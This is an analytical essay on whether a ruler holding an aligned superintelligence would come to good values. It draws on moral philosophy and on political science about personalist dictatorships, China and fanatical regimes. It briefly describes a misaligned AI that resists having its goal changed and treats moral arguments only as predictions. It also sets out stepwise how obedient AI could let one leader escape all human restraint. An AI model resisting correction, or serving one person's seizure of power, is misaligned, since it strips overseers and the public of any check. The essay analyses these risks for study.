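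Even a ruler who felt safe could relax his control without making his subjects any safer. He might let them speak freely and give each of them a fortune, while keeping an AI that could quickly take it all back.

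## Whether reflection would lead any ruler to good values

Herd expects a ruler with nothing to fear to become kinder because his circumstances would no longer corrupt him. A separate, philosophical reason for hope is that he would have plenty of time to think, and anyone who learned enough and thought carefully enough might arrive at good values, wherever he started. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, mentions that a surprising number of its draft readers believed something like this. They thought even a world dictator might well work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it.

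Reflection, meaning the revision of one's values through learning, argument and experience, could lead any ruler to good values in two ways. First, there might be a moral truth that a superintelligence could find and explain to him. He would also have to act on it, and people often fail to do what they believe is right. Second, even without a moral truth, human values might be similar enough underneath that reflection would bring everyone to roughly the same values, which is called moral convergence. The ruler's starting values would then not matter, provided that he really did reflect and then followed the result. If there is no convergence, and no moral truth that motivates the people who learn it, a cruel ruler might stay cruel after reflection and only become more consistent.

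### Extrapolating humanity and extrapolating one man

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to spell out what an AI would have to do to reflect on people's behalf. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A wouldn't help him, because he only asked for it to get the diamond. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition, and extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose under better conditions.

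In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but the AI can see that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his old plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should ask what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

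Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should extrapolate the wishes of all humanity and act where they agree. He wanted it to model people growing up together and influencing each other, rather than each person deciding alone. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, though he had second thoughts about building that rule in from the start. A later version, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the central condition that the AI acts only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to become paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else.

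An AI that extrapolated only a dictator's volition would still improve his knowledge and reasoning, but it would drop the parts of the proposal that involve other people, so nobody else's objection could block what he wanted. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the AI before it started, but a dictator could appoint himself to that role.

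Yudkowsky wasn't sure that extrapolation would bring out the best in people. He worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of them would turn out to care about kindness. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. In that case, a ruler picked at random would have a one in five chance of being kind, which is better than humanity as a whole would do. If the percentages were reversed, humanity would probably forbid the torture, but a random ruler would have a one in five chance of allowing it. So extrapolating one person is a gamble even when most people are good. Dictators also aren't picked at random, so their odds could differ from these.

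He also asked what would happen if members of al-Qaeda built the AI. Suppose they are clever enough to succeed, fear their own mistakes, and ask themselves what advice would stop an atheist American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were building it instead. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an. They might advise him to extrapolate everyone's volition, and then realise that they should take the same advice. A dictator who reasoned like this would give up his special position before the AI had extrapolated anything, but one who was certain that he ought to own the world would have no reason to ask what someone else should do in his place.

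### The case for convergence

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the main traditions of moral philosophy disagree less than they seem to. He thought the best versions of Kant's ethics, of theories based on agreement, and of rule consequentialism (which tells us to follow the rules that would make things go best) support the same principles. He also thought that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. Absolute power is a strong distorting influence, so even if Parfit was right about people in general, his view may not help much in predicting what a dictator would come to value.

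Michael Huemer pointed out in a 2016 paper that societies with very different traditions have moved towards liberal values over the past few centuries. They have abolished slavery, given women the vote, and turned against torture and wars of conquest. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually been discovering moral truths. If he is right, a superintelligence might discover the rest much faster.

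MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that we can learn much from this trend about where reflection would lead. Our values come from the same history, so naturally we approve of its direction. Liberal values may have spread because liberal societies did well in an industrial economy, because countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform, or by luck. Their spread would look less inevitable if Germany had won the Second World War. None of these causes would keep improving values once machines did all the work. Many past improvements also came because the victims protested or went on strike. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

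Outside pressure can change even sincere beliefs. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, after the church's president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on a ruler of the world.

Today's agreement may also be shallow. Someone who thinks that only pleasant experiences matter and someone who thinks that satisfying people's desires matters will both want to build hospitals, because good health serves both aims. With advanced enough technology, the first might fill the galaxy with beings in undifferentiated bliss, who would have few desires to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set off from the same spot. After ten metres they must still be close together, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

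### The case against

Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma" (2006) challenges the belief in moral truths that don't depend on what we value. Natural selection strongly influenced human values. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, our values could be close to it only by a remarkable coincidence. If selection favoured ancestors who could see the truth, we need to explain why seeing it helped them. It is simpler to suppose that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children was right. Darwin suggested that if humans lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A superintelligence that helped such people reflect would have to start from those values.

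Street accepts that, on her view, even a Caligula who wants above all to torture people has no reason to stop if he is perfectly consistent and has made no mistake of fact or logic. Real tyrants are much less consistent, and most want other things that their cruelty makes harder to get, so reflection could still improve them, though it wouldn't necessarily do so.

One could reply that moral truth is whatever our reflection would lead to. LessWrong's *Normative extrapolated volition* describes such a theory, in which asking what is right means asking where our present way of making decisions would lead if we knew more and had considered more arguments. This explains how we could find moral truth, but the answer depends heavily on who "we" are. If a dictator's reflection leads somewhere different from yours, he has no reason under this theory to follow yours.

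Joe Carlsmith has been sympathetic to the idea that you should value what an idealised version of you would value, but in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) he worries that it is circular, indeterminate and too passive. Somebody has to choose which idealised version counts, and can only do so using the values they already have. Different ways of idealising a person may also give different answers, with nothing to make one of them correct. Suppose you love hot food, and then learn that the heat of soup and the heat of chillies are unrelated. You might then value either one, both or neither, without making a mistake. Carlsmith also thinks that you can't keep trying to match the person you would become forever, because at some point you have to decide what sort of person to be. A ruler couldn't leave this decision to a superintelligence, because he would first have to tell it what counted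 as a better version of him.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if there is a moral truth and the superintelligence finds it, that truth would strike most people as weird or even alien, and a short explanation might not persuade them. They compare this to telling a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE why online privacy matters.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs have to motivate the people who hold them. Internalists think that if you really believe stealing is wrong, you must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. Externalists think you could believe it and not care. On either view, a ruler can avoid being changed by reflection. If moral beliefs do motivate, a ruler who suspects that the moral truth would move him to give up power has a good reason not to look for it. If they don't, he can learn the truth, accept it, and rule as before.

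It also matters whether the ruler wants to do whatever is best or just has a few causes he likes. A ruler devoted to helping the poor may have no interest in hearing that something else is more important. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people are like this. For example, you might believe that after countless years of reflection you would no longer put your partner's interests above a stranger's, and still buy your partner a birthday present. Political leaders usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken.

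Enormous wealth would let the ruler do good at little cost to himself, but today's very rich give away only a modest share of what they could. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year without drawing down their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that. This isn't encouraging, though it is only weak evidence about what someone who owned galaxies would do.

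### How narrow the target is

Even if reflection greatly improved a ruler's values, the future might still fall far short of the best one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as valuable as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They think few futures would qualify unless people deliberately aimed for them.

By the standards of nearly every moral outlook, the world is a moral catastrophe, though the reasons differ. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year. People who care about animals point to the tens of billions living in misery on farms, and many religious people believe that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. These outlooks can't all be right, but if any one of them is, most people are making an enormous moral mistake without noticing.

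Technology would add new ways to go wrong, and often no option is safe on every reasonable view. If people could own digital minds as they own software, vast numbers of them might live much worse than they needed to. If digital minds could vote, they might soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. A galaxy of blissful machines would be wonderful if only pleasant experience matters, but nearly worthless if a good life also needs friendship and understanding.

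Their toy model scores a future by multiplying five factors. Three quarters of futures score below about 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. A ruler who scored 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth would create a future worth about 0.03.

Even rulers who came to accept the same moral theory might want very different futures. Two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. Each might think the other's future had lost nearly all the value it could have had. Members of free societies can disagree in this way too, but they can bargain with each other.

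### Trade between people with different values

People with different values can often make a deal that each considers an improvement, which philosophers call moral trade. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering. Similarly, if people who wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia took the Milky Way and those who wanted as much happiness as possible took all the other galaxies, both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might share a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

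MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. MacAskill once expected a surviving humanity to achieve less than 1 per cent of the future's potential value. He now says 5 to 10 per cent, partly because of arguments like these.

A single ruler would have hardly anyone to trade with. A billion of his subjects might care deeply about digital minds, but if he already owned everything, they would have nothing to offer him. There might also be no one in power with the right values. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would both reach the right moral view and want to act on it. The chance that a group of n people picked at random includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 1 per cent for a single ruler, about 7 per cent for a committee of seven and about 87 per cent for an assembly of 200. Even in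 a group that included such a person, that person would need to control something that the others wanted.

A ruler who was unsure of his own values could imitate trade between moral views by dividing the universe among those he found plausible, though this would take more humility than most dictators have shown.

Dividing power is also dangerous because it lets people make threats as well as trades. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he pays her. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, on many moral views, carrying out even a small share of such threats could cancel most of the future's value or make the future worse than extinction. A ruler who controls everything has no one to exchange threats with.

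Some values also make a deal impossible. No arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to kill. A fanatic may regard any compromise as a betrayal, however much he would gain from it.

### A ruler who wants to be more devout

Fanatics are also a problem for the hope that an AI could improve a ruler by working out what he would want on reflection. People who worry about ideological fanaticism argue that a fanatic may not want to be better informed. He might wish to be more devout, more obedient and less troubled by doubt, and an AI that helped him change in these ways would make him more dangerous.

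One example is a hypothetical theocratic leader who gets a superintelligence in 2040. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and sponsored terrorists around the world. He has also let his men rape female prisoners before executing them, because he believed this would ensure the women were damned. If he learned that his creed was false, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had been largely right. An AI acting in his interests might try to spare him this by changing the world to match his beliefs instead.

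This probably would not count as reflection. The leader believes that God wants these things, much as Fred believes that the diamond is in box A. If there is no God, or God wants something else, the leader has made a factual mistake. An AI that hid this from him would be flattering him, not extrapolating his volition. Yudkowsky also considers a Fred who refuses to discuss whether box A might be empty, but who would be indignant if he opened it and found nothing. Yudkowsky calls that Fred's volition muddled, which is a reason not to treat a believer's refusal to listen as final.

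This reply works only if the cruelty depends on the belief. After forty years in power, the leader might love the creed for its own sake, or hate his enemies so much that he would find another reason to punish them. Yudkowsky's proposal also has an internal problem, because it says that the AI should extrapolate people in the way they would wish, and a man who thinks doubt is a sin would wish the AI to leave doubt out. The designers could insist on facts and open argument anyway, and he might well become kinder as a result. But the outcome would then depend on their idea of good reflection as well as on his values.

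Reflection probably wouldn't have a chance to improve a ruler's values, because he could refuse to reflect, and he wouldn't have to be a fanatic to do so. In the World Values Survey, about 30 per cent of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science. A conqueror who only wants a bigger empire may be easier to reason with than a believer, since he can change his mind without betraying anything he holds sacred.

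### Whether convergence would also rescue a misaligned AI

If reflection can lead a tyrant to good values, perhaps it can do the same for an AI. The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI risk of treating AIs as an alien "other" and wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Someone who expects a dictator to eventually reach good values but is sure that an AI never would needs to explain the difference.

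After reflection, humans might converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that many people believe this, but they think it less likely than either hardly anyone converging or a good share of humans, AIs and aliens all converging. Human preferences are too vague to lead different people to the same narrow set of values. Something about the world itself would have to lead them there, such as much better arguments for the correct view, and those arguments should be available to an AI as well.

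If they are right, convergence favours the dictator over the AI less than people might expect. If hardly anyone converges, reflection can't be relied on to make either future good, and if convergence is broad, it could make both good. For illustration, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that only humans converge and a 45 per cent chance of each of these other two cases. Suppose also that a ruler or AI who reflects, converges and acts on the result creates a future that scores 0.5, and that all other futures score 0. If the ruler's chance of reflecting and acting on the result is r, his expected score is r × 0.55 × 0.5. If the AI's chance is a, its expected score is a × 0.45 × 0.5. The AI does better if a is more than about 1.22 times r.

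There are good reasons to expect a to be smaller than r. A human ruler has many conflicting wants, so someone can appeal to one of them to argue against another. An AI that wanted only paperclips could understand all moral arguments and use them only to predict what people would do. It would also have a reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing its goal. And if we learn what is good partly by experiencing it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is possible, an AI without feelings would lack some of the evidence.

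But an AI trained on human writing might have mixed and conflicting wants too. It would not lose power by changing its mind and, unlike the theocrat, would have no lifetime of atrocities to justify. Whether an AI would reflect better than a dictator therefore depends on how it is misaligned, especially on whether argument could still change its goals.

Some people wouldn't accept the AI's future even if it reflected well. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if they thought hard about morality and did nothing that humans would find offensive. Others believe the best futures must differ radically from humanity today, including in their values. The "humanity forever" view favours the dictator only while he stays recognisably human, and after a few thousand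 years of reflection with a superintelligence he might seem as strange to us as the AI.

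## Rule by one person and rule by a party

The hope that a ruler would soften, or develop better values through reflection, mostly applies to rule by one person. The Chinese Communist Party, however, has about 100 million members, and officially a committee makes its biggest decisions. If several people must agree on what a superintelligence does, the character of any one of them matters less. But superintelligence might also help one of them get rid of the others.

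### How political scientists tell them apart

Geddes and colleagues classify an autocracy by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a dominant-party regime, a ruling party controls them and can at least sometimes constrain its leader. In a personalist regime, one leader has discretion over policy and appointments. He may have a party and an army, but neither can stop him.

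A regime can move towards rule by one person or towards rule by a party. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work*, treat Communist Party rule in China as one regime under several leaders, though Mao had far more personal power than Hu Jintao. They therefore also measure personalism year by year, defining it as the leader's "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power".

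Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* describes the eight indicators behind this measure. Four concern civilian politics: whether the leader gives out high office for personal loyalty, has created a new party since taking power, controls appointments to the party's executive committee, and has a committee that merely approves his decisions (or no committee). The other four are whether he personally controls the security forces, promotes officers for loyalty, has set up his own armed units, and jails or kills officers without a fair trial. A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1. Scores tend to rise quickly early in a leader's rule and level off after about twenty years.

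### What goes with one-man rule

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2020) found in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* that repression increases as power becomes more concentrated in the leader. But Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) remark in *The Personalist Penalty* that personalist dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than other kinds. Both can be right, since a party may already run a very repressive state, and its leader may make it more repressive by escaping the party's control.

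*Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) examines leaders' personal control over the security forces between 1946 and 2010. Major nonviolent uprisings began in only 3.8 per cent of the years studied. When a leader's control was one standard deviation higher, the yearly chance of an uprising was 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower. When uprisings did occur, these leaders used more repression, especially in the first year. Their regimes were also less likely to become democracies, by an estimated 2.2 percentage points a year. That estimate is about as large as the average yearly chance of democratisation, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

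One-man rule also seems to make war more likely. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold leaders to account for starting conflicts, and that civilian insiders are more sceptical of force than military officers are. Personalist leaders face no insiders with that power. A contributor to an ISSF roundtable on her later book concludes that civilian dictators who answer to an elite can be as peaceful as democracies.

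The evidence on policy errors is indirect. Blattman and colleagues report average annual growth from 1961 to 2010 of 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies with working institutions and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. Over fifty years, an extra percentage point of growth makes a country 64 per cent richer than it would otherwise be. The Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary that the gap doesn't appear on every measure of personalism. Blattman and colleagues link the gap to low private investment, poor public services and conflict, and suggest that personalist rulers may also decide badly because nobody dares tell them the truth. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a model in which a dictator's decisions get worse over time. Repression raises the stakes of losing power, so the dictator picks loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more mistakes.

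Personalist regimes usually end badly for the ruler. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of ousted personalist leaders went into exile, went to prison or died, compared with 37 per cent of leaders ousted from dominant-party regimes. Force helped end more than 80 per cent of personalist regimes and more than 60 per cent of party regimes. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force were followed by democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of the others.

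A ruler with a superintelligence would make fewer blunders, as Herd expects, and would have less reason to start a war to save himself if he couldn't be overthrown. But it would matter more than it does now that no one could refuse him, because he could do much more.

### Why allies can restrain a dictator

No court can force a dictator to keep his promises to his allies. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who can use his position to take power from the ruling coalition, whose members try to deter him by threatening a coup. He has to share power as long as they could plausibly carry out the threat. Svolik calls this a contested dictatorship. In an established dictatorship, the dictator has gathered so much power that the threat no longer works.

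Dictators have good reason to take such threats seriously. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or conventions, and that almost half involved the military. A politburo may also restrain a ruler, as Boix and Svolik (2009) note, but only if somebody can act when he ignores it. His allies also need to be able to promise him safety if he cooperates, and a general can hardly promise that if his junior officers might mount their own coup.

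A dictator can escape this restraint gradually. For example, a hypothetical minister would lose 4 units of whatever he cares about if he joined a coup that failed. The leader makes a small power grab, and the minister loses 1 unit. Joining a coup to reverse it is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. The chance is 70 per cent, so he lets it pass. The leader uses his new power to replace some commanders, then repeats the process. Eventually the leader makes a grab that would leave the minister 8 units worse off. Joining a coup would now be worthwhile if the chance of success exceeded 4/(4 + 8), or a third, but the chance has fallen to 20 per cent.

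AI that obeyed only the leader could take this process to its end:

1. The AI monitors officials and reads their reports. The leader's allies could still depose him, but they struggle to plot without his finding out.
2. Machines guard the leader, the capital and the communications network. A general can no longer arrest him with a few hundred men.
3. Machines replace most soldiers and police. A general who objects has nobody to command.
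4. AI replaces officials and engineers, so a strike or quiet refusal to cooperate costs the leader almost nothing.
5. His remaining allies keep their jobs only because he likes having them there. They can't threaten him, and he has no practical reason to keep his promises to them.

Dictators already try to get similar obedience from people. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his son Qusay and filled it with kin and members of loyal tribes, who could expect to suffer if he fell. According to Chin and colleagues, loyalists may be less competent, and the units that miss out on favours have more reason to defect. If the leader could be sure an AI was obedient, relying on it would avoid both problems.

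The leader's allies may see the switch to AI coming. Their best chance to remove him would be before the machines guarded the capital, so the switch could provoke a coup. It might also provoke a purge, since the leader can foresee that risk. A failed coup would probably help him because, as Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note, it temporarily weakens the threat from other insiders and gives the leader a reason to act against them.

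The same technology could protect power-sharing within the committee. An AI that accepted major orders only when five of seven members agreed would enforce their bargain more reliably than the threat of a coup. But the members would have to have it built that way before any of them controlled it alone, and they would have to trust the engineers who built it.

### Whether a committee would be safer

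Herd is fairly optimistic about a single ruler but thinks a small group would probably be safer still. In a footnote to *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he argues that roughly averaging the members' desires would remove most of the risk that truly horrible values prevail. His argument depends on the AI being aligned so reliably that no member could gain from a power struggle.

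The benefit of sharing power could be large. Suppose a single ruler has a 1 in 20 chance of being horrible, which is within Herd's range for a very bad outcome. If a committee of seven decides by majority and each member independently has the same chance of being horrible, the chance that at least four are horrible is about 1 in 5,000.

Voting may protect people better than averaging does. If the AI averaged seven people's wishes, one sadist would get a seventh of what he wanted, which could mean enormous suffering when resources are nearly unlimited. A rule that let any member veto cruelty would prevent this. But if any member could veto everything, a horrible member could block rescues and reforms, and there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one of the seven is horrible.

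In practice, the members would not be independent. A leader who picks his colleagues may pick people like himself, or people too frightened to disagree. *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric* (2025) examines more than 1,000 annual speeches by Russian governors between 2007 and 2023 and finds that governors' rhetoric became more political after colleagues were arrested. When each member is trying to look loyal, seven people can vote for something that none of them would have done alone.

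The committee might also not last. Its members would have a very strong incentive to seize sole control of the superintelligence, and a divided elite is easy to exploit. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite the argument that a dictator can bargain with each member of a factionalised group separately and so win their support in return for small concessions.

A small chance of collapse into one-person rule could make a committee worse, in expectation, than a misaligned takeover. For illustration, suppose a horrible future scores −20, any other autocracy scores 0.1, and a misaligned takeover scores 0. A single ruler with a 5 per cent chance of producing a horrible future has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 20, or about −0.9. A committee that stays together has an expected score of about 0.096, but this falls below zero if the chance of collapse exceeds about 10 per cent.

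### Mao, the leaders after him, and Xi

China had a Politburo throughout Mao's rule, but it did little to restrain him. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao. Mao turned on him, and colleagues who knew Peng had a point joined in denouncing him. The famine caused by the Leap went on to kill tens of millions of people. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to break the party leaders he distrusted, and used students to attack them. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, died in custody. Jessica Weeks groups Mao with Saddam Hussein as an unchecked personalist leader, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison profile of her research, *Jessica Weeks*.

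Even Mao depended on people who could disobey him. In July 1967, soldiers and workers in Wuhan seized one of his envoys while Mao was in the city, and Mao left in a hurry by plane. He later relied on the army to restore order. Less than a month after his death in 1976, other leaders arrested his widow and her closest allies with the help of the head of his bodyguard. An army and a bodyguard of machines that followed Mao's wishes might have prevented both the seizure and the arrests.

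The leaders who followed Mao had suffered under one-man rule and tried to prevent its return. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two terms, and the party developed customs about retirement. Political violence on Mao's scale did not recur, which supports the case for committees up to a point. But Deng Xiaoping and other elders, some of whom held no top office, settled the leadership's split over the 1989 protests by sending in the army. Collective leadership also kept the one-child policy for about 35 years.

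*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) used contemporary China as its example of regular, institutionalised leadership change. Xi Jinping became general secretary that November. He then removed powerful rivals through an anti-corruption campaign, reorganised the army and put himself in charge of new policy committees. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. His other two main posts, head of the party and head of the military commission, are more powerful than the presidency and had no formal term limit, so the vote mattered mainly as a sign that nobody could stop him. In 2022 he took a third term as party leader and filled the top committee with allies.

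A party's rules can hold for decades and then give way within about five years, even without superintelligence. Xi's China is still not purely one-man rule, since he governs through a huge party that could outlive him. But anyone who expects the Party to control a superintelligence collectively has to explain why its members would be better able to restrain a leader who had one than they were to restrain Xi.

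### Whether callous people win

A struggle for control might also favour malevolent people. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who study ways to reduce suffering risks, made this case in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020). By malevolence they mean high levels of sadism and the dark triad traits (narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness), which they think Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably had. Ruthlessness helps in a violent struggle, and malevolent people may want power more than others do. Althaus and Baumann worry most about those with the self-control to hide these traits, and they want researchers to develop tests for malevolence that are hard to fake.

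The evidence from living leaders is thin. In a 2020 study, Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared experts' ratings of 14 autocrats with ratings of other politicians who had run in elections. The autocrats scored higher on all three dark triad traits. But the experts knew what these men had done in office, so they may have inferred cruel personalities from cruel policies. The sample also left out rulers who never face an election, including China's. People who diagnose dead dictators also know what those dictators did, and they tend to diagnose the worst ones rather than typical ones.

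Studies of ordinary workplaces suggest a smaller effect. A 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Even a weak correlation can matter when very few people reach the top. Suppose the correlation is 0.07, psychopathy and the tendency to gain power both follow bell curves, and one person in a million becomes a ruler. About 5 per cent of rulers would be among the most psychopathic 2.3 per cent of the population. If the correlation were 0.3, nearly 30 per cent would be. Nobody knows the correlation for power struggles inside a dictatorship. Herd guesses that powerful people are only modestly worse than average.

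Selection could make a committee's collapse worse, because the winner would not be a random member. If 10 per cent of winners were horrible instead of 5 per cent, the committee in the earlier example would score below zero once its chance of collapse exceeded about 5 per cent. A long party career might screen out some reckless people before they get near the top, but it didn't screen out Stalin.

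### What outsiders know about Xi

Xi's well-known biography fits several accounts of his values. His father, a senior revolutionary, fell from power in 1962, and Xi spent about seven years of his youth in a poor village during the Cultural Revolution. These experiences might have taught him to hate arbitrary power or convinced him that only people with power are safe. He later joined the party that had persecuted his family, and he has demanded loyalty to it.

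Observers disagree about what Xi Jinping believes. In a 2009 US diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, a professor who had known Xi when they were young called him exceptionally ambitious and pragmatic, and said that ideology did not drive him. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who has met Xi many times, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that he is a sincere Marxist-Leninist. The professor's account is second-hand and predates Xi's rule, while Rudd relies heavily on speeches and party texts, which any Chinese leader would fill with Marxist language.

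Xi's record shows that he will accept harsh repression to protect the Party's rule and what he sees as national unity. It doesn't show whether he would hurt people if he had nothing to gain, how much he cares about foreigners, or whether he would want his own values to bind China after his death. He has always had political reasons to be cruel or to withhold kindness. He is also 73, so the first Chinese leader to control a superintelligence may be a successor whom outsiders know even less about.

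## How autocracies differ from one another

The next rulers of China, Iran and Abu Dhabi will each inherit an official doctrine, a list of enemies and a set of habits about how far the state intrudes on private life. These inheritances differ so much that "an autocracy with aligned superintelligence" has no single expected score. In the earlier committee example, a horrible future scored −20 and any other autocracy scored 0.1. On those numbers, a state with a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the horrible future has an expected score of about 0.08. A state with a 1 per cent chance scores about −0.1, which is worse than an empty universe. Nobody can measure such small chances for real states, but some features of a regime should raise or lower them.

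### What matters once power is secure

Much of what people study about autocracies, such as how they rig elections or buy off generals, would matter little in a regime that nobody could overthrow. Its rulers' beliefs would matter more, and fanatical beliefs are the most worrying.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on LessWrong, defines ideological fanaticism by three traits that reinforce each other. Fanatics dogmatically believe that some book, party or leader cannot be wrong, and they treat doubt as wicked. They divide the world into a good "us" and an evil "them", whom they hate. They also accept any violence that serves the cause. The danger falls sharply if one trait is missing. For example, a Nazi with real doubts might change his mind, and a dogmatist who hates nobody has no motive for mass murder. Martin Luther King had strong convictions but was not a fanatic,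 because he listened to evidence, worked with people of other races and rejected violence.

One commenter on the essay objected that the Mongols slaughtered people to build an empire, without thinking their victims evil, and tolerated many religions. The reply was that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had chosen him to rule, and that a pure conqueror would have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. I think both points are right as far as they go, and that conquest determines how many people a regime rules, while fanaticism has more effect on how bad the worst outcomes are.

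A regime's ideology also determines whose interests its rulers consider. Rulers who care only about their own nation might give everyone else nothing, and rulers who care about all humans might still ignore digital minds.

Some regimes want people to believe in their ideology, while others only want them to obey. A regime that only wants obedience can ignore doubts that citizens keep to themselves, and it has even less reason to look for them once rebellion is impossible. A regime that wants sincere belief would still have a reason to find out what people really think, and a superintelligence might make that easy.

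Finally, some rulers want to be left alone in their own country, while others want to remake the world and would be able to try with a superintelligence.

### Five autocracies

States often ignore their own official documents, so the documents are only a rough guide to these features. Iran's constitution bars punishing anyone merely for a belief, yet Iranian courts have jailed many Baha'is. Russia's constitution bars compulsory state ideology, but a 2022 law punishes people for what they say about the army. The constitution of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) protects worship, but in 2024 the state news agency, WAM, reported a mass trial of dissidents.

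Rulers' own words can be more revealing. Examples include the essay on Ukraine that Vladimir Putin published seven months before his 2022 invasion and Kim Jong Un's speech to North Korea's parliament in January 2024. North Korea refused entry to a United Nations commission of inquiry, whose 2014 report relied heavily on testimony from people who had escaped. The Chinese Communist Party's constitution sets out its doctrine, and Pew Research Center polling gives some idea of what its members believe.

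| State | Signs of fanaticism, or of its absence | Who counts | Belief or obedience | Aims abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Pew found in 2023 that 40% of Party members believed in feng shui, which hardly fits Marxist materialism | The Party's constitution separates "the people" from "enemies" | The Party's constitution tells members to study Marxism and oppose "feigning compliance" | The Party's constitution promises not to interfere in other countries' internal affairs |
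| Russia | State propaganda mixes religious themes with nationalist myths, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* | Putin's essay calls Russians and Ukrainians one people | The 2022 law allows up to 15 years in prison for "false information" about the army | Putin's essay says Ukraine can be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia |
| North Korea | The UN inquiry described an official cult of the leader | The UN inquiry found that the state ranks citizens by family background | The UN inquiry described indoctrination from childhood | Kim's speech gave up on peaceful reunification with South Korea |
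| Iran | The constitution makes the state's Islamic character unalterable | The constitution recognises only Zoroastrians, Jews and Christians as religious minorities | The constitution requires all laws to follow Islamic criteria | The constitution supports the struggles of the oppressed everywhere |
| UAE | The constitution protects worship that respects custom and public order | The constitution bans discrimination between citizens, who are roughly a tenth of residents | WAM reported 43 life sentences in the 2024 trial | The constitution supports Arab and Islamic causes and friendship with all nations |

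The fanaticism essay names only North Korea, Iran and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its output. The essay finds worrying tendencies in China and Russia but considers both far from truly fanatical. The UAE's ruling ideology looks less dangerous than Iran's, but a ruler there whose power was secure might still decide that he owed nothing to the foreign workers who make up most of the population.

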